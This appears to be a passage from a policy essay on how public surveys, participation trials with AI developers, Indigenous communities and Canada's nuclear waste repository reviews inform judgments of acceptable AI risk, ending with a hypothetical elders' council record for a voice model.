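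Schuett and colleagues describe their results as suggestive rather than authoritative. About two-thirds of the respondents who gave a location lived in the US, the UK, France or Canada. The averages reasonably reflect what policy specialists in those countries thought in 2024, but they are a poor guide to what a small language community would want.

### An open consultation with 45 participants

The researchers also ran a public consultation on the OECD's AI website from July to October 2024. The 45 participants had to log in and answer open questions about useful publications, limits on computing power and other types of threshold. The OECD announced the consultation in a blog post, by email and on LinkedIn, so it mostly reached people who already followed AI policy. Participants included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, as well as Lennart Heim and Sara Hooker, who had written or co-written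 two of the three publications participants recommended most often.

Such a consultation can raise arguments that a questionnaire's designers missed. For example, fourteen participants suggested thresholds based on where a developer deploys a system and how many people it reaches. Such a threshold could cover a voice assistant for a small community, which a limit on computing power would never do. But the consultation can't show how common any view is among the public, because the participants selected themselves. It also can't show that people are indifferent to relational harm, because no question covered it.

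In early 2025, the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute brought together developers, regulators and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, the participants acknowledged that thresholds involve many value judgments, and that "quantification bias" can hide this when the threshold is a probability. People may mistake a limit of one in a billion for a scientific finding, although somebody chose it. An average agreement score can mislead in the same way, since the figure of 1.04 for affected people does not measure how much say they should have.

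### Do Australians want AI to be as safe as flying?

A 2025 survey asked 933 Australians what risk they would accept from AI. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reports that 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

The "4,000 times" in the title compares the risk of dying on a commercial flight with forecasts of an AI catastrophe. Noetel puts the flight risk at 1 in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year, and the AI risk at 4,000 times that according to expert forecasters and 30,000 times according to AI experts. Noetel's article doesn't show the calculation, but both figures can be approximately reproduced from a 2022 forecasting tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).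 "Superforecasters" are people with a strong record of predicting world events.

| Step | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Probability that AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100, including extinction | 2.13% | 12% |
| Expected deaths among 8 billion people | 44.4 million | 312 million |
| Expected deaths per year, over 75 years | 592,000 | 4.16 million |
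| Multiple of 150 aviation deaths per year | 3,947 | 27,733 |

The third row assumes that a catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of humanity. For the superforecasters, the sum is 0.0038 × 8 billion + (0.0213 − 0.0038) × 800 million. The researchers may have calculated this differently, but these numbers also fit Noetel's opening comparison of the risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day, since 592,000 deaths a year would fill between five and six 300-person airliners a day.

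If this reconstruction is right, both sides of the ratio are in deaths per year worldwide, but the risk Noetel puts beside it is per flight. Spread over everyone alive, 592,000 deaths a year is an annual risk of about 1 in 13,500 per person. That is about 2,200 times the risk for somebody who takes one flight a year, but only about 110 times the risk for somebody who takes twenty. The aviation limit that Ziosi and colleagues cite is per flight-hour and covers aircraft failures, not passenger deaths. A developer that promised "aviation-level safety" would have to specify which of these measures it meant. It would also have to estimate total risk, whereas many AI organisations now estimate only marginal risk, the difference from a baseline they have chosen.

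The comparison with daily crashes is misleading in a more important way. The superforecasters thought there was about a 98% chance of no such catastrophe this century and a small chance of an enormous one. Averaging turns that belief into a steady toll of 592,000 deaths a year, which is the simplification that Kaplan and Garrick objected to. The choice between 4,000 and 30,000 also depends on whether one believes the superforecasters or the specialists. Karger and colleagues report that neither group substantially changed the other's views during four months of discussion. Both sets of forecasts predate ChatGPT.

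None of this undermines the 94% figure, because respondents made a value judgment that AI should be no more dangerous than flying, and that judgment would stand even if the real gap were much smaller. It is harder to turn the judgment into a test. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that each use carries a risk below 1 in 30 million would therefore take about 90 million trials without a failure. Even then, laboratory trials provide little evidence about a catastrophe that depends on how people and AI systems interact over decades.

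*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying high-risk AI statistically. The public would determine the acceptable failure rate, and engineers would then test whether a system meets it. The paper's model for the public's task is aviation's limit of one in a billion, which is a strange choice because that limit came from expert consensus and passengers had no vote on it.

### How much a poll answer depends on the question

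According to Noetel, 80% of the same Australians would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

These answers suggest that many people give catastrophe far more weight than the benefits they might lose. But the question about delay treats the reduction in risk as certain. Respondents didn't have to consider that a delay might fail because another country carried on, or that a relative might die waiting for a drug that AI would have found. Some of the 80% would presumably change their minds if the reduction were uncertain, as it would be with any delay a real government could offer.

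Other Australian polls show how much wording can matter. The Lowy Institute, a think tank, found that 65% of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits in late 2026, up from 64% in March and 52% in 2024, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026). A January 2026 poll for the Safe AI Campaign, which campaigns for regulation, put the figure at 46% (*Australian attitudes towards AI regulation*). The campaign's summary describes this as both "nearly half" and "most". Opinion is unlikely to have moved 18 points between January and March, so the two polls probably offered different answer choices, such as a middle option.

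Survey answers given as probabilities are even less stable. When the organisers of the forecasting tournament surveyed the general public, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% with one question format and 1 in 15 million with another. A developer that based a risk threshold on a single public survey could therefore change the threshold by orders of magnitude through its choice of format. Polls are much better evidence of whether people want stricter or looser limits. Several polls with different wording and sponsors suggest that the public wants stricter limits than it believes are in place.

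### What developers did with the public's answers

Developers are free to ignore the results of these surveys, but in some participation trials a developer has agreed beforehand to consider what participants say. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence technology, ran one of the earliest such trials with OpenAI in June 2023. It recruited a group of 1,000 Americans that matched the national population in age, gender, income and region, and asked them to complete a sentence about what they wanted to ensure when making AI safe for the public.

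*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (Collective Intelligence Project, 2023) reports on an exercise in which participants picked the statement they preferred from each pair and could add their own. The organisers had written 92 of the 136 statements, but the five that scored highest all came from participants. The top statement warned about relying too much on something people don't understand. One participant compared chatbots to satellite navigation, which had stopped people from memorising routes, and feared that people would lose the ability to think critically in the same way. The warning describes a harm without quantifying it, and the organisers, who had set out to find risks that developers could test for, had not put it first.

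The organisers also removed statements before the vote, including duplicates, insults and those they "could not action on", such as "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." They had a practical reason, since OpenAI was very unlikely to shut down in response. But because they removed this statement, the results don't show how many participants would have agreed with it. An auditor who saw only the final ranking would conclude that the public wanted good governance of AI, without knowing that participants had no chance to vote for "no AI".

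As it had promised, OpenAI attended a discussion with six participants and responded to the report. The company wrote that it agreed on the need for better evaluation of overreliance. Most of its response lists work it was already doing, such as grants for research on democratic input. The response gives no date for a new evaluation and doesn't identify any decision that the exercise changed.

Later that year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and used the results to write a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. Researchers turned the popular statements into instructions that a model could learn from, dropped those that divided the participants, and trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the two models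 were about equally capable and that the public's version had less social bias. The experiment showed that public statements can shape a model's behaviour in a way others can measure. It had much less effect on Anthropic's product, where the company added one principle from it, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3 in 2024.

That single principle is still an unusually clear example of influence, because a reader can trace it from a public vote to a commercial model. The rule about dropping divisive statements deserves more scrutiny. It protects a minority from having a bare majority's wishes built into the model, but it also removes demands that matter greatly to a minority if most people reject them.

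The next consultations were more international. OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they did not, OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on and changed some passages. The Collective Intelligence Project has also held repeated *Global Dialogues*, each with about 1,000 people from dozens of countries. Any developer may use the results, but this is voluntary.

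In June 2026, the University of Queensland (2026) also reported on an expert panel on AI catastrophes, which used the Delphi method over three anonymous rounds. Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech, a research group, commented that the public suffers most of the harm from AI but has little power to reduce it, and that laws and treaties may be necessary because competition discourages developers and governments from slowing down. If Slattery is right, competition may lead a developer to release a model even after listening sincerely to the public's concerns.

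### Consultation as cover

Critics of public participation have long argued that listening can be a way to avoid sharing power. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US urban programmes, ranked forms of participation on eight rungs. She put consultation on the fourth and counted it as tokenism, because citizens may speak but have no assurance that anyone will act on their views. Citizens begin to have real power on the sixth rung, partnership, where they can negotiate. By that standard, all the trials with OpenAI and Anthropic were tokenism, since the companies kept the power to make every decision.

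Mona Sloane and colleagues applied the criticism to AI in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They warn of "participation-washing", in which a company uses people's involvement to make a system look legitimate, or benefits from their work without giving them a fair share. A developer could do the first in a safety case by supporting a claim that the risk is acceptable with the statement "we consulted 1,000 members of the public", which would be true even if most of them had objected.

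Defenders can reply that consultation is useful even when it transfers no power. The Americans in the 2023 exercise identified overreliance as a priority when the organisers' own statements did not, and a developer can use a good warning whoever makes the final decision. A random sample also includes people whom no organisation represents, whereas giving power to the groups that turn up to negotiate might favour those with time and lawyers. The organisers accept part of the criticism, and the Collective Intelligence Project recommends tying public input to decisions.

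Both sides have a point, and the disagreement matters less once a developer has to say what the consultation was for. If the developer was looking for overlooked hazards, it should be judged on whether it investigated what it heard, not by Arnstein's ladder. If it cites the consultation as a reason why a risk is acceptable, the criticism applies in full, because people who could not have stopped the release have not accepted the risk by answering questions about it. The deleted statement from 2023 suggests checking whether participants could have said no and whether a reader could tell if they had.

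### Statements that communities made on their own terms

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster owned by tribes in the far north of New Zealand, chose its own question, whereas someone outside the community chose it in every exercise described so far. Te Hiku had decades of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and wanted software that could transcribe them. In 2018, it asked Māori speakers for help, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition software and refused to give them to large technology companies. Under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori concept of guardianship, Te Hiku is the data's guardian, not its owner. Outsiders have to ask for access, and Te Hiku expects the benefits to return to Māori.

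OpenAI released a speech recognition system called Whisper in 2022, and its training data included more than 1,300 hours of te reo Māori from the internet. Members of Te Hiku's language project responded in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (2023), asking where the company had obtained the recordings, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to build a model from them and release it to everyone. They also tested Whisper on te reo and found it performed poorly.

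This statement combines several kinds of judgment that a developer would have to treat differently. Anyone with suitable recordings can repeat the test, and OpenAI could answer the question about where the data came from. But the claim that Māori should control recordings of their language is a value judgment and a claim to standing. A more accurate version of Whisper would not answer that claim and might make the grievance worse, because a better product built from the same recordings would compete with the one Māori speakers built for themselves.

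A survey could hardly have produced such a statement. In New Zealand's 2023 census, about 214,000 people reported that they could hold an everyday conversation in te reo. A pollster would need nearly 40 random samples of 1,000 people from the whole world to expect to find one of these speakers. Even a sample large enough to include many of them would record only each person's answer to the pollster's question, not an obligation to the ancestors on the tapes or the conditions under which the guardians would agree to share the tapes.

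Indigenous groups have also made broader statements. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's CARE principles (2019) call for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics in the use of Indigenous data, whereas the usual emphasis is on making data as open as possible. The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) grew out of workshops in Hawaiʻi with participants from Indigenous communities in several countries. It asks designers to start from the needs and protocols of a particular place, and to consider what relations people should have with AI systems and what obligations follow. The contributors expressly avoid speaking with a single voice, and some chapters are stories and designs, not policy.

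In 2023, the Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations chiefs across Canada, objected that the federal government had drafted an AI bill without consulting First Nations, whose rights the bill could affect. The objection was mainly about procedure, so a poll showing that most First Nations people liked the bill would not have answered it. The bill lapsed in early 2025.

These statements carry different kinds of authority. The Assembly speaks through a political structure, Te Hiku speaks as the guardian of particular recordings, and the position paper largely presents its contributors' own views. A developer that cited any of them as "the Indigenous view" would repeat the mistake of averaging, because it would attribute one position to peoples who have not agreed on it. Some Māori speakers may well be glad that Whisper exists. Their opinion is relevant to whether the software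 is useful, but it doesn't give them, or OpenAI, the right to release recordings that other families entrusted to Te Hiku. It is harder to settle who has a right to be heard about a model used worldwide than who may speak for a set of recordings.

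## Canada's nuclear waste repository: a safety case judged by communities

A nuclear waste repository stays in one place, so its neighbours are easier to identify than the people an AI model will affect. Since the 1970s, Canada has been planning to bury its used reactor fuel deep in the Canadian Shield, the ancient rock under much of the country. The fuel will remain hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years. In 1998 a federal panel examined a detailed numerical argument that burial would be safe and concluded that, on balance, it adequately demonstrated safety from a technical perspective but not from a social one. The search for a site then came to depend on finding communities willing to host the repository. In 2026 one of those communities, Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, is assessing the project under its own law while federal regulators assess it under Canada's.

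### Forty thousand simulations

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a federal corporation, spent more than 15 years and $575 million developing the concept. AECL proposed to seal the fuel in containers, pack clay-based material around them and rely on hard, sparsely fractured rock to hold back whatever leaked. The panel, chaired by the retired civil servant Blair Seaborn, had to judge the concept without a site. Seaborn recalls in *Insights from the Panel Review Process* that the lack of a site frustrated many members of the public.

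The panel's reasoning is set out in the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Safety and Acceptability of the AECL Concept*, an archived chapter of its report. The regulator at the time, the Atomic Energy Control Board, required AECL to calculate risk as a sum over all significant scenarios:

R = p₁d₁h + p₂d₂h + … + pₙdₙh

Here p is the probability of a scenario, d is the radiation dose it would cause, and h is the probability of a health effect per unit of dose. The regulator's limit was a risk of one in a million a year, and it used 0.02 per sievert for h. A dose of 0.05 millisieverts a year that was certain to occur would therefore just reach the limit (0.00005 × 0.02 = 0.000001). That dose is about a sixtieth of natural background radiation.

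AECL ran its computer model about 40,000 times, each time drawing the inputs at random from ranges that experts had chosen. It later ran a second study of a site with much poorer rock. The doses in the last column follow from the limit of 0.05 millisieverts.

| Result | Margin below the limit | Dose in a year |
|---|---|---|
| First study, average of 40,000 runs | More than 5,000,000 times | Under 0.00000001 millisieverts |
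| First study, worst single run | About 1,350 times | About 0.00004 millisieverts |
| Second study, 14,000 runs | About 25 times | About 0.002 millisieverts |

Margins this large can hold even when the inputs are badly wrong. In 1991, for example, international experts raised their estimate of the harm per unit of dose about fourfold. An increase of that size would still leave the average more than a million times below the limit.

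The margins offer much less protection against a mistake in the model itself. If none of 40,000 random runs exceeds a limit, a statistician can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 13,000 combinations of inputs would exceed it. But every run used the same description of how water moves through rock, so if that description was wrong, more runs would have repeated the error.

### Reviewers who distrusted the model and still said yes

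The Scientific Review Group, a team of experts advising the panel, called AECL's assessment "unreliable". It said nobody could use the assessment to determine whether the concept was safe, and singled out its model of the rock as inadequate. The Canadian Geoscience Council, which represented 13 professional societies, considered the modelling reliable enough for its purpose.

The Scientific Review Group nevertheless recommended that the search for a site begin. Its confidence came from the barriers themselves: fuel that barely dissolves, well-engineered containers, a clay-based seal, and rock likely to contain very old, salty groundwater. The regulator's staff thought AECL's environmental impact statement did not make the case by itself, but other national and international assessments gave them enough confidence to proceed.

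Some of the most important technical support for the repository therefore came from experts who had rejected the calculation and made a qualitative judgment instead. Another geologist could challenge their reasoning by disputing whether such rock was common in the Shield. The dispute that followed was not one of quantitative experts against an emotional public.

### One set of criteria, two conclusions

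The panel judged safety by seven criteria and applied all of them twice, once from a technical perspective and once from a social one.

| Criterion | Technical perspective | Social perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Meets regulatory limits robustly | Reasonable assurance, at a site chosen for the purpose | Not convincingly demonstrated |
| Thorough and participatory scenario analysis | Complete enough for further work, but not thorough and participatory | Too few scenarios, with no sign that lay people helped choose them |
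| Realistic data and models | Good enough to start designing for a real site | Not good enough for that |
| Sound science and good practice | Sound, with some challenges left | Too little social science and Indigenous knowledge |
| Flexibility | Considerable | No clear limits on how far the design could vary |
| Feasibility | Feasible with enough money and staff | Too little information on how AECL would find a site |
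| Peer review | Extensive | Little by social scientists or ethicists |

From the technical perspective, AECL had "on balance" demonstrated safety well enough for an early concept. From the social perspective, it had not.

The models row shows how the same evidence could support both conclusions. From the technical perspective, the work only had to justify the next step, and the heavier burden of proof would come at a later licensing decision. From the social perspective, a mistake could gravely harm people far in the future, so delay was better than approving a concept that might fail. This is the choice Shrader-Frechette described between guarding against false alarms and guarding against missed harms, and better geological data would not have settled it.

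The panel used "social" to cover three concerns beyond public opinion: whether institutions could manage a hazard that would outlast them, how many scientific uncertainties remained, and how severe and reversible the worst outcomes would be. Several of its complaints were as technical as AECL's case. For instance, it objected that the regulator required quantitative proof for only 10,000 years, although AECL's own estimated dose was still rising after 100,000 years.

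Other complaints were about what AECL had left out. Its long-term assessment counted only fatal cancers and serious genetic effects. Health Canada, the federal health department, wanted it to add non-fatal cancers and the stress and anxiety of people living nearby. AECL had also assumed that human activity would not fundamentally change the environment around the repository, reasoning that trying to predict such changes would be futile. That was a fair reason to leave them out of a forecast, but it did not show that they would be harmless.

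### Who gets to list the scenarios

The panel found from both perspectives that AECL had failed to carry out a participatory scenario analysis. AECL's experts had chosen the scenarios and estimated their probabilities. The Scientific Review Group found no mention of non-experts in that work and objected that AECL had not considered worst cases. The panel wanted scenarios that reflected life in rural, remote and Indigenous communities, where families living off the land might be exposed in ways that city families would not.

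AECL had tried to show that nothing would go wrong if reasonable assumptions held. Raymond Vles, who reviewed the modelling for the Scientific Review Group, suggested instead using the model to show what would have to happen before people received an unacceptable dose. The public and decision-makers would then judge how likely that was.

A developer could do the same with the voice assistant for medicinal plants. Suppose tests show that one in 1,000 identifications from a photograph ends in a poisoning, and the community considers more than two poisonings a year intolerable. The assistant would reach that limit at 2,000 identifications a year. Villagers know how often people gather plants and how many would trust an identification from a photograph, so they are well placed to judge whether 2,000 is likely, without having to give a probability.

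### Does public opinion belong in a judgment of safety?

The regulator's policy for the review was to consider deep burial acceptable if the assessment showed that it could probably meet the technical requirements for health, safety, security and environmental protection. This is close to the obvious objection to a social perspective, which is that public hostility cannot cause a container to leak. The panel called the regulator's view "rather narrow".

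The objection is right about containers, and it identifies a real problem with the panel's approach. The panel required an acceptable concept to pass six tests:

1. It has broad public support.
2. It is safe from both a technical and a social perspective.
3. Its developers worked within a sound ethical and social framework.
4. Indigenous people support it.
5. Its advocates have compared it with the alternatives.
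6. A stable, trustworthy organisation proposes it and a trustworthy regulator oversees it.

Public distrust could count against a project under the first and last tests, and again under the second as a reason to call it socially unsafe. An engineer could reasonably ask the panel to keep distrust out of the second test.

But removing distrust would not have reversed the social finding. The missing health effects, the narrow list of scenarios and the still-rising dose would have remained, and all three concern harm that the repository might do. Participants at the hearings also complained that the regulator had set its standards with little public input.

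The panel concluded that AECL's concept did not have the required level of acceptability, and it advised against looking for a site until an approach had broad public support. The panel's evidence on public support was the weakest part of its case. One participant counted 144 presentations since mid-January 1997 that rejected the concept or expressed grave doubts. About a month before that count, the Risk Assessment Society had told the panel that speakers came from the extremes and did not represent Canadian opinion. The panel acknowledged that it was difficult to tell how representative they were. Its evidence of Indigenous opposition was firmer and included 20 resolutions by band councils and Indigenous associations.

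An outsider can check most of this reasoning because the panel traced statements to numbered submissions and dated transcripts, named its criteria, and described the steps that might change its conclusion. Not all members agreed with every view in either account, but the chapter does not identify who disagreed or on what.

### Towns that volunteered, and a vote that stopped a repository

Parliament passed the Nuclear Fuel Waste Act in 2002. The panel had wanted a new agency independent of the waste producers, but the Act required the producers to set up the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO). After a national study, the NWMO began looking in 2010 for an informed and willing community. Towns could ask to learn more and later withdraw.

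The Algoma News' *Nuclear Waste Workshop Offered Wawa an Alternative to Industry Information* (2026) describes how this began in one Ontario town. Wawa's council wrote to the NWMO in May 2011 to express interest. The NWMO presented to the council on 19 July, and nine days later the environmental coalition Northwatch held a workshop in town. Northwatch argued that residents needed independent information from more than one source. That is a sensible condition for any community's consent, because people who have heard only from the developer can't easily tell what it left out.

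Ontario Power Generation abandoned a separate repository project after the Saugeen Ojibway Nation voted against it. The company had wanted to bury low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste, such as used filters and reactor parts, at the Bruce nuclear site beside Lake Huron, in the Nation's territory. A federal review panel concluded in 2015 that the project was unlikely to cause significant environmental harm, but the company had promised in 2013 not to build without the Nation's support. On 31 January 2020, members voted 1,058 to 170 against the repository, and the company withdrew its application later that year.

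The refusal was decisive because the company had made support a condition beforehand. If it had promised only to "take the vote into account", it could have cited the favourable federal review and carried on. The vote did not show that the review panel had miscalculated the risk, and the company did not need to believe that it had. The vote applied only to that repository, and the NWMO continued to consider South Bruce, another municipality in Saugeen Ojibway territory, for the used fuel until 2024.

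### Wabigoon Lake's decision to continue

In November 2024 the NWMO chose a site in northwestern Ontario, with Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation and the township of Ignace as hosts. Wabigoon Lake is an Anishinaabe community of about 1,100 people. According to IAIA's *Exercising Anishinaabe Jurisdiction*, a conference session chaired by a representative of the Nation, 87.4% of the members who voted had chosen to continue into the regulatory phase. This percentage does not show how many members voted.

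In its statement of 28 November 2024, Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation said the project could continue only if the NWMO proved that it would be safe, respect the environment and protect Anishinaabe values. The Nation would judge this through its own Regulatory Assessment and Approval Process (RAAP). This is a form of Indigenous-led impact assessment, which an Indigenous nation runs under its own law and with its own methods. The 2024 vote was therefore not final consent. A member could vote yes because they thought the project deserved a thorough examination, and still oppose building it.

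The RAAP rests on Anishinaabe law, and the Nation regards it as an exercise of its sovereign rights. It covers safety, environmental protection and Anishinaabe values. In Anishinaabe law as the Nation describes it, the land is alive and people are its caretakers for future generations, so the assessment covers harm to that relationship even if nobody receives a radiation dose. The Nation has written its long-standing legal principles and ways of making decisions into policies, procedures and assessment tools that it can apply consistently.

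Written procedures make the process easier to audit for people who can see them. Until the Nation publishes its criteria, outsiders can check that it promised an assessment but not whether the assessment followed its own rules. The conference session, planned for 2027, would be the first time the Nation publicly shares lessons from the RAAP. The Nation may have good reasons to keep some material private, particularly knowledge that belongs to families or ceremonies.

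### Two reviews of one project

The federal review is a joint one. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Notice of commencement of an impact assessment* (2026) marks its formal start on 3 July 2026. The agency's *Cooperation Plan* (2026) describes a repository for about 5.9 million bundles of fuel, with roughly 160 years of preparation, operation and monitoring, and sets out these steps:

1. The NWMO submits an impact statement and applies for a licence to prepare the site.
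2. An independent review panel, including a member of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, holds hearings and reports to the environment minister.
3. The federal cabinet decides whether the project is in the public interest.
4. The review panel, acting as the Commission, decides on the licence.

NWMO's *Regulatory process* estimates hearings in 2029, a decision in 2030 and the start of construction in 2033.

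The two reviews will share some of their evidence. The NWMO told Wabigoon Lake's council in a letter, *Follow-up to July 29, 2025 Correspondence* (2026), that it is taking part in both at once and working to harmonise its impact statement with the RAAP. This should spare the community from going through the same study twice. But if both reviews relied mainly on studies led by the NWMO, their agreement would be weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent investigations. The geological evidence is also still developing. According to NetNewsLedger's *NWMO cites ancient groundwater at Revell site as regulators continue review* (2026), the NWMO argues that ancient groundwater at the site supports its safety case, although sampling has been limited.

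The NWMO cannot build if the federal cabinet refuses, even if Wabigoon Lake approves. A refusal by Wabigoon Lake should also stop the project there, because the NWMO has stated that the Nation's agreement to host the repository is contingent on approval through the RAAP. This is less certain, however, because the hosting agreement is confidential and outsiders can't see what remedy the Nation would have if the NWMO went ahead anyway.

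Federal procedure does not give a clear answer. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's draft *Indigenous Engagement and Partnership Plan* (April 2026) encourages the RAAP and lets the Nation bring its outcomes "into the integrated assessment". This treats the Nation's conclusion as information for the federal panel, whereas the Nation regards it as a decision. The agency also aims to secure free, prior and informed consent, meaning agreement that an Indigenous people may give or withhold before a project that affects it goes ahead. But cabinet could still approve a project without that consent.

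In October 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the approval of another nuclear waste site, a disposal facility near Chalk River, Ontario, after a challenge by Kebaowek First Nation. According to Mach (2026), *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law*, the court held that the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples does not automatically override Canadian law. A First Nation that relies on the Declaration alone therefore has less certain protection than one with a hosting agreement that binds the developer.

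The federal timetable may also change. In June 2026, ministers proposed listing the repository as a project of national interest under the Building Canada Act (World Nuclear News, *Canadian repository put forward for federal support*, 2026). Sarah Law writes in *Canada issues notice about nuclear waste repository as possible national interest project* (2026) that a listing would probably speed up federal approvals for the $26 billion project. The campaign group We the Nuclear Free North argues in *Federal Initiative to Fast-Track Approvals for Deep Geological Repository* (2026) that a listing would guarantee approval whatever the evidence on safety. The nearby city of Dryden also opposes the listing (American Nuclear Society, *Canada*, 2026). A listing would not change Anishinaabe law, but an early federal approval could put pressure on Wabigoon Lake to finish its own review.

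### The neighbours who were not asked to host

Other First Nations dispute whether Wabigoon Lake's consent is enough. Grand Council Treaty #3 is the traditional government of the Anishinaabe Nation in Treaty #3, whose 28 First Nations include Wabigoon Lake. In its *Detailed comments on omissions and deficiencies in the Initial Project Description* (2026), the Grand Council objects that the NWMO's description of the project treats it as just another organisation to engage with. It argues that the NWMO has broken Manito Aki Inaakonigewin, the Nation's law on protecting the land, which requires developers to disclose a project's potential effects and seek the consent of the Nation as a whole. The NWMO commits to seeking free, prior and informed consent only from the affected people of Wabigoon Lake.

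Both sides of this dispute rely on Anishinaabe law, but they disagree about whether the authority to consent lies with one community, the whole treaty nation or both. Grand Council Treaty #3 has been negotiating with the federal agency and the NWMO over how to apply its law, rather than simply rejecting the repository. In May 2026, it asked the agency to harmonise the federal guidelines with that law. It is for the Anishinaabe, rather than a federal official, to decide which level of their government can speak for the land.

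Eagle Lake First Nation, whose reserve is about 60 kilometres from the site, challenged the site selection in court in December 2024. Nishnawbe Aski Nation, which represents First Nations further north, declared its lands a "Nuclear Waste Free Zone" in 2005. The Grand Council also questions the NWMO's preliminary conclusion that significant harm is unlikely. The NWMO acknowledged that its baseline data did not yet represent Indigenous communities, so it had little basis for ruling out significant effects on them.

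Ignace is a host community even though it is about 43 kilometres from the site, while the small community of Borups Corners is only about 10 kilometres away. The Grand Council points out that Ignace has no jurisdiction outside its boundaries. People along the transport routes would also bear some of the risk, and they had no vote on hosting.

### From a repository to an AI model

A developer could adopt the Seaborn panel's practice of applying the same criteria from two perspectives and publishing both results. In the safety case for the hypothetical Model M, biologists might find adequate evidence that the model can't help an attacker, while people living near laboratories might find that nobody had asked them what could go wrong. A single average score would hide the second finding. The panel also required an acceptable concept to pass both the technical and the social assessment, so a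 good result on one could not make up for a poor result on the other.

Wabigoon Lake's staged decisions would also be useful for AI. A developer could ask a community's permission before recording its language, again before training a model and again before releasing it. Agreement at one stage would let the work continue without committing the community to the next. The last decision has to come before release, because the developer cannot retrieve model weights that people have already downloaded if the community changes its mind.

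The repository's long timetable is much harder to reproduce for AI. Fourteen years passed between the start of the site search and Wabigoon Lake's vote, and the NWMO expects another nine before construction. The community had time to commission studies, hold ceremonies and argue. An AI developer may replace a model before a community has finished its first round of meetings. A community could instead set standing conditions for a class of models, but it would be consenting to systems it had never seen.

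Geologists also have evidence that AI developers lack. Old groundwater can indicate how slowly water has moved through the rock over a very long time, and the rock will be much the same when the federal panel reports. A new model has no comparable history, and its users and tools can change within months of a safety test.

The largest difference is that a general-purpose model has no site. Canadian officials can measure the distance from the repository to each reserve and list the nations to consult, although people still disagree about who belongs on the list. The developer of a chatbot used in every country has no location to start from. The plant assistant is an easier case, because its developer could identify, before making the first recording, the community whose language and knowledge it needs.

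## Recording a qualitative judgment so that an auditor can check it

A developer that knows which community to ask still has to record the answer in a form an outsider can check. Methods from other fields can help, although none was designed for a community's judgment about an AI model and none is enough by itself. Health researchers rate how much confidence a qualitative finding deserves, environmental scientists grade the origins of their numbers, and safety engineers record each doubt alongside the claim it could undermine.

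### A record from an elders' council

In this hypothetical example, with invented figures, a developer plans to release a voice model for a language with 4,000 speakers. It trained the model on 600 hours of recordings, 40 of which came from a radio archive and contain ceremonies. The community's council of elders finds that synthetic ceremonial speech breaks the authority by which people pass on knowledge, but gives no probability. A full record could look like this:

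| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who spoke | The elders' council. Ten of its eleven members attended, and nine agreed to publish their names. |
| Mandate | By custom, the council decides who may speak at ceremonies. The community assembly confirmed this in writing and asked the council to examine the model. The council has no authority over everyday speech. |
| Information | The developer's description of the model, a list of the recordings and a demonstration of 20 requests. The council chose an independent adviser, whom the developer paid. |
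| Procedure | Three meetings over five weeks, in the language. The developer's staff left after the demonstration. Elders spoke in order of age until nobody wished to add anything. The secretary read the finding aloud and the members approved it. |
| Finding (translated) | "We asked the machine for a greeting, and it spoke the opening words of a ceremony. Nobody gave it those words. When it speaks them, it breaks the authority by which we pass on what we know. No help with learning the language is worth that. We do not agree to the release of a machine that can speak them." |
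| Reasons | An elder gives the opening words to a person who is ready, in front of witnesses. Listeners trust what that person teaches because they know who gave the words. Thirty years ago, a man learned them from a radio broadcast and led a ceremony, and two families disputed his teaching for years. A sealed annex contains further reasons. |
| Dissent | Two members would let relatives abroad hear the opening words, because they have no elder nearby. One of the two also doubts that the broadcast caused the dispute. Both let the finding stand. |
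| Scope | Ceremonial speech from this model and its later versions, in any voice. The finding does not cover conversation, spelling or translation. |
| Conditions for revision | The council will meet again if testers it has chosen cannot get the model to produce the opening words, or if the assembly asks it to. A more accurate voice would not change the finding. |
| Developer's answer | The developer accepts the report about the greeting. In its own test, 12 of 200 requests about ceremonies and formal greetings produced ceremonial speech. It will delete the 40 hours of ceremonies, retrain the model and let the council's testers try it. It has not said whether it would release the model without the council's agreement. |

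The finding contains all four kinds of judgment. The remark about the greeting is a factual report, and the broken authority is a relational harm. The council then makes a value judgment about what the harm would be worth, and ends with a refusal.

Because of the scope line, an opponent of the model can't cite the council against a spelling checker, and the developer can't present the council's silence about everyday conversation as approval.

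### How much confidence the council's account deserves

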